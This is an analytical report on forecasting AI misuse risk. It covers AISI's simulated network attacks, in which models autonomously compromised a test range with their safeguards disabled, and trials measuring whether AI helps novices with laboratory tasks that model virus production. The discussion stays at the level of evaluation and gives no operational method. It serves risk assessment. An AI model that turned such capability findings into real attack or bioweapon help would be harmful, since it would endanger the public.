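A mistake in the network's configuration made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to break into outward-facing computers before reaching the protected internal systems, but the mistake let them reach those systems from the start, though without login details. AISI called this "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker is treated as already partly inside.

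In terms of the chain rule, the results measure the chance of taking control given access to the internal systems, but not the chance of gaining that access. Even with twelve perfect runs from inside, models that could get in only 5% of the time would complete the intended attack about 5% of the time. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol still holds as long as that model started with the same access.

Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the separation between parts of the network and test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. This would be both a repair and a very useful experiment for the product model. Dividing the success rate from outside by the success rate from inside would estimate how often a model gains access, provided that models that break in by themselves then do as well as those that start inside.

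#### The missing defenders

Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, but no people watched for attacks and no human or AI team responded to them. AISI had also disabled both the models' safeguards against hacking and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A real attack would have to succeed at every technical step without being stopped along the way.

Speed would matter a great deal if defenders were present. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, according to Help Net Security. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an attack in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would escape them 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack 11% of the time. At these speeds, two models with perfect scores on the undefended range would have success rates that differed fourfold against these defenders. Real detection would depend more on what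 a model does than on how long it takes, so this is only a rough guide to how much defenders could matter.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Describing the risk as a share of networks is more useful than giving a single completion rate, because an attacker can look for easy targets.

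The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve its performance.

### What component scores could have foretold

Component scores gave a fair general warning before April 2026. Models began to solve expert challenges about a year before one completed The Last Ones, which would have been enough time to start building safeguards. But no one could have used the scores to identify Mythos Preview as the first model that would finish, or to predict that it would finish three times in ten. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a more direct sign that a complete attack was near, because it was measured on the attack itself, where the model had to join the steps together.

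Irregular's results would have supported a similar warning about GPT-5.6 Sol's successor. Sol scored 94% on network tasks and 85% on flaw-finding tasks, which left little room for improvement on the tasks themselves. Under the product model, however, those scores were a reason to expect a jump in performance on long operations.

Zero Energy is a harder case because AISI's forecast was wrong even though it had more data on component skills than almost anyone outside the companies. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress exceeded AISI's forecasts throughout 2026 even though AISI kept revising them upward. This counts against the judgement of well-informed testers more than against the product model, because AISI has not published a calculation showing that it reached its prediction by multiplying component scores. Because of the misconfiguration,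 the models also solved an easier problem than the one AISI had made its prediction about.

Once one model has completed an attack, it is much simpler to forecast when others will. In July 2026, AISI reported that in its tests, two leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models. Haigh used a lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models would probably match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He did not have to list the steps of an attack or assume anything about their independence, but his method can only predict the spread of an ability that some model already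 has.

More detailed results from The Last Ones could settle part of the dispute about chains without any new simulated attacks. For each model, AISI could publish the share of attempts that reached each of the 32 steps and the number that ran out of tokens there. If most failures cluster at one or two steps, component tests should concentrate on the skills those steps require. If attempts run out of tokens at many different points, it would be better to measure efficiency. If failures grow steadily more common towards the end, the next experiment should compare these runs with others that start halfway through the attack.

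## Biological misuse, where people carry out the steps

An AI model carries out every step of a simulated cyberattack itself, but in biology it can advise while people still do most of the physical work. Its test score therefore measures only one of the factors that determine whether a step succeeds. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, a novice understands and follows it 60% of the time, and the laboratory work then succeeds in half of those cases. The step succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% of the time. Perfect advice would raise that only to 30%, while enough practice to raise the success rate of the laboratory work to 80% would raise it to about 43%.

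### How one physical stage can limit the whole

OpenAI organises its biological tests around a five-stage process: forming a plan (ideation), obtaining materials (acquisition), producing enough of the agent (magnification), preparing it for use (formulation) and releasing it. Anterola and colleagues adapted this process into their own chain and noted whether the main barrier at each stage is information, physical skill or checks by institutions.

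When information raises one stage's success rate, it raises the chance of completing the whole chain by the same factor, so tripling a stage's rate from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the overall chance. But if another stage stays at 0.01, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however much the other stages improve. If the remaining three stages are each at 0.5, the tripling raises the overall chance from 0.025% to 0.075%.

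Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information matters. GPT-5 scored near the maximum on OpenAI's written questions for all five stages, but Anterola and colleagues count those questions as evidence only about planning. A correct answer about a physical stage does not show that a reader could do the work. None of the tests they reviewed measures the final stage, delivery, by itself.

### Why the biological model has no number

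Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from cyberattacks in dollars but declined to do the same for biology. Modellers can use police and company data to correct their estimates of how many cyberattacks occur and how often they succeed. The base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so experts can estimate each stage of an attack, but nobody can check those estimates against outcomes.

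A threshold could instead be based on a test, as their cyber threshold is based on AISI's simulated attack. They found no widely accepted biological test that covers the whole chain and leaves room for models to score higher. The closest are Anthropic's trials in which experts write plans with and without AI. Experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and experts using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the twofold signal that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise.

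Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold they would want, which would apply if, in a simulation built from experts' estimates, AI multiplied the chance of completing the chain by more than a set factor, such as two. The gain would have to come mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Otherwise, gains on planning questions could trigger the threshold while the physical stages still blocked nearly every attempt.

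They also warn that simply multiplying the steps' probabilities can make the risk look too low, because acquisition and delivery may each have several routes. Experts disagree about how well one route can replace another, which probably depends on the attacker's skills.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on people's laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They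 received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own equipment and materials. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was success at all three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials. The table gives the results for each task, with the product of the three core rates added.

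| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| Product of the three core rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Actual success at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

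In both groups, more people finished the workflow than the product predicts, because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. About nine people in the internet group managed virus production, and five of them completed all three tasks. Dropouts explain only a little of this. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, but even if none of them had passed any task, accounting for dropouts would raise the predictions only to just under 3% and 2%. Differences in ability probably matter more. In the internet group, for example, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture.

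### Whether gains on single tasks carried through

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the work. It succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. None of the differences in task success was statistically significant across all participants, though the difference in cell culture was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions.

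These gains did not show up in the whole workflow, which four people completed with AI and five without. If the gains had multiplied across the steps, the AI group's completion rate would have been about two thirds higher than the other group's. The trial cannot rule that out, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the groups almost equal. A trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11%.

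Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For these AI models and users, a small benefit is more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely. According to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, most specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a bigger effect.

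The trial's completion rates of 5% to 7% apply to only part of the five-stage process. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to prepare or release anything.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A low success rate at a laboratory task does not necessarily mean that novices lack manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation for the cloning task by reviewing the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work, and they could do this entirely on a computer.

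| Point reached in the cloning task | People | Share of those at the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had asked for several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Counting only the 29 who began the physical work properly prepared raises the success rate for that work from 21% to 41%. Much of the apparent lack of manual skill was therefore a wrong choice made earlier, often on an AI model's advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

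Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. A third of the original 12 finished the whole workflow. If a third of the 25 had also done so, the AI group's completion rate would have doubled to about 11%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

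### Other trials and newer models

AI helps novices much more clearly when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Even there, novices did not get all the help the models could give. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, so only part of that gap comes from the people. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used pictures to help diagnose problems.

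AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar advantage in writing protocols. The odds of producing a feasible written protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people using the internet alone. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for these studies, so readers can't tell how many would have succeeded without AI. The people who used the model more may also have succeeded more often because they were more determined and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success in cell culture, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

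Earlier laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no benefit from AI and one with ten that suggested a benefit.

Newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on what the laboratory decided. The scores may understate the agents' judgement, because a laboratory's own decision is not always the only good one. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but they often failed to use knowledge they had until they were given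 a one-sentence hint, which a novice who does not know what to ask cannot supply.

### The case that physical work is a real barrier

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI uses the product model to argue that novices will rarely succeed. Olvera points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of finishing, and says that AI substantially helps with only the first of the difficult steps. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

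In the same calculation, much depends on AI continuing to help with only a few steps. If AI raised the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 90%, the chance of finishing would go from 0.8% to 4.6%. Retries could also raise it, but Active Site's participants rarely finished even with unlimited attempts over eight weeks. That result supports Olvera's conclusion better than the seven-step calculation does.

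### The case that the barrier could fall quickly

A physical step limits the chain only if the person lacks the skill to do it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people in biosecurity rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because basic laboratory skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse. This is the judgement of experienced laboratory scientists rather than a trial result. Active Site's results partly support it, since more than half of the novices learned cell culture even without AI.

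People who already have the skills gain the most from better advice. Suppose AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 0.5 to 0.9. A novice who can carry out a correct plan 5% of the time goes from a 2.5% chance of success to 4.5%, while an expert who can do so 80% of the time goes from 40% to 72%. Both chances rise 1.8-fold, but the novice gains 2 percentage points and the expert gains 32. The effect would be hard to detect in a trial with novices, but the same advice could matter greatly if even a few skilled people wanted to cause harm.

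Automation could remove a manual step. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks launched a service in March 2026 that prices experiments described in plain language and runs them on automated equipment. Customers of such a service need to get past the provider's checks instead of having the manual skill themselves. If a novice would succeed at a step 10% of the time and the service 95% of the time, checks that stop 95% of harmful orders would cut the attacker's chance of success to under 5%, lower than by hand. If the checks stopped only half of those orders, the chance would be about 48%. The effect of automation on risk therefore depends heavily on screening, which is one of the four defences RAND recommends, along with controls on information, early detection and the ability to trace an attack.

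Automation does not yet seem to have changed much laboratory work. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, also reported by R&D World, only 1% saw AI delivering value in the laboratory itself. The published shares for different areas add up to less than 100%, so each respondent may have named only the area where AI helped most. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that guide laboratory workers through smart glasses and robots as signs that the physical barriers are weakening, but none of their examples demonstrates a complete attack. They conclude that the physical stages limit the chain today and that evaluators should keep checking whether they still do.

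### A trial that could separate the two cases

Repeating Active Site's trial with newer models would show whether better advice now helps novices finish, but not how much further they could get, because a poor result could still come from either bad advice or a lack of manual skill. Adding a group that could put written questions to a human expert would separate the two, since the expert would approximate a nearly perfect AI adviser that cannot do any of the physical work. If that group also rarely finished, manual skill would be the barrier, and further improvement in written advice would matter little. If it often finished and the AI group did not, the barrier would be the quality of the AI's advice, and the next model could remove it.

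A fourth group could use AI and hand one difficult step to an automated laboratory. A large rise in completion would show that this step had been limiting the chain. All groups would work on the same harmless workflow, and the researchers would publish how many people passed both tasks in each pair, so that others could see how strongly success at one task correlated with success at the next.

METR gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would change the assessment of risk. Detecting that gain over Active Site's internet group would take about 80 people per group, or 320 across all four groups. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but METR says most costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and METR wants a new trial about every six months.

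Trials with skilled participants are more urgent if experts gain the most, but they are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Researchers could begin with trained laboratory workers on a harmless procedure that is new to them. If AI raised their completion rate much more than it raised novices', a threshold based on novice trials would be triggered too late to account for the people most able to use the help.
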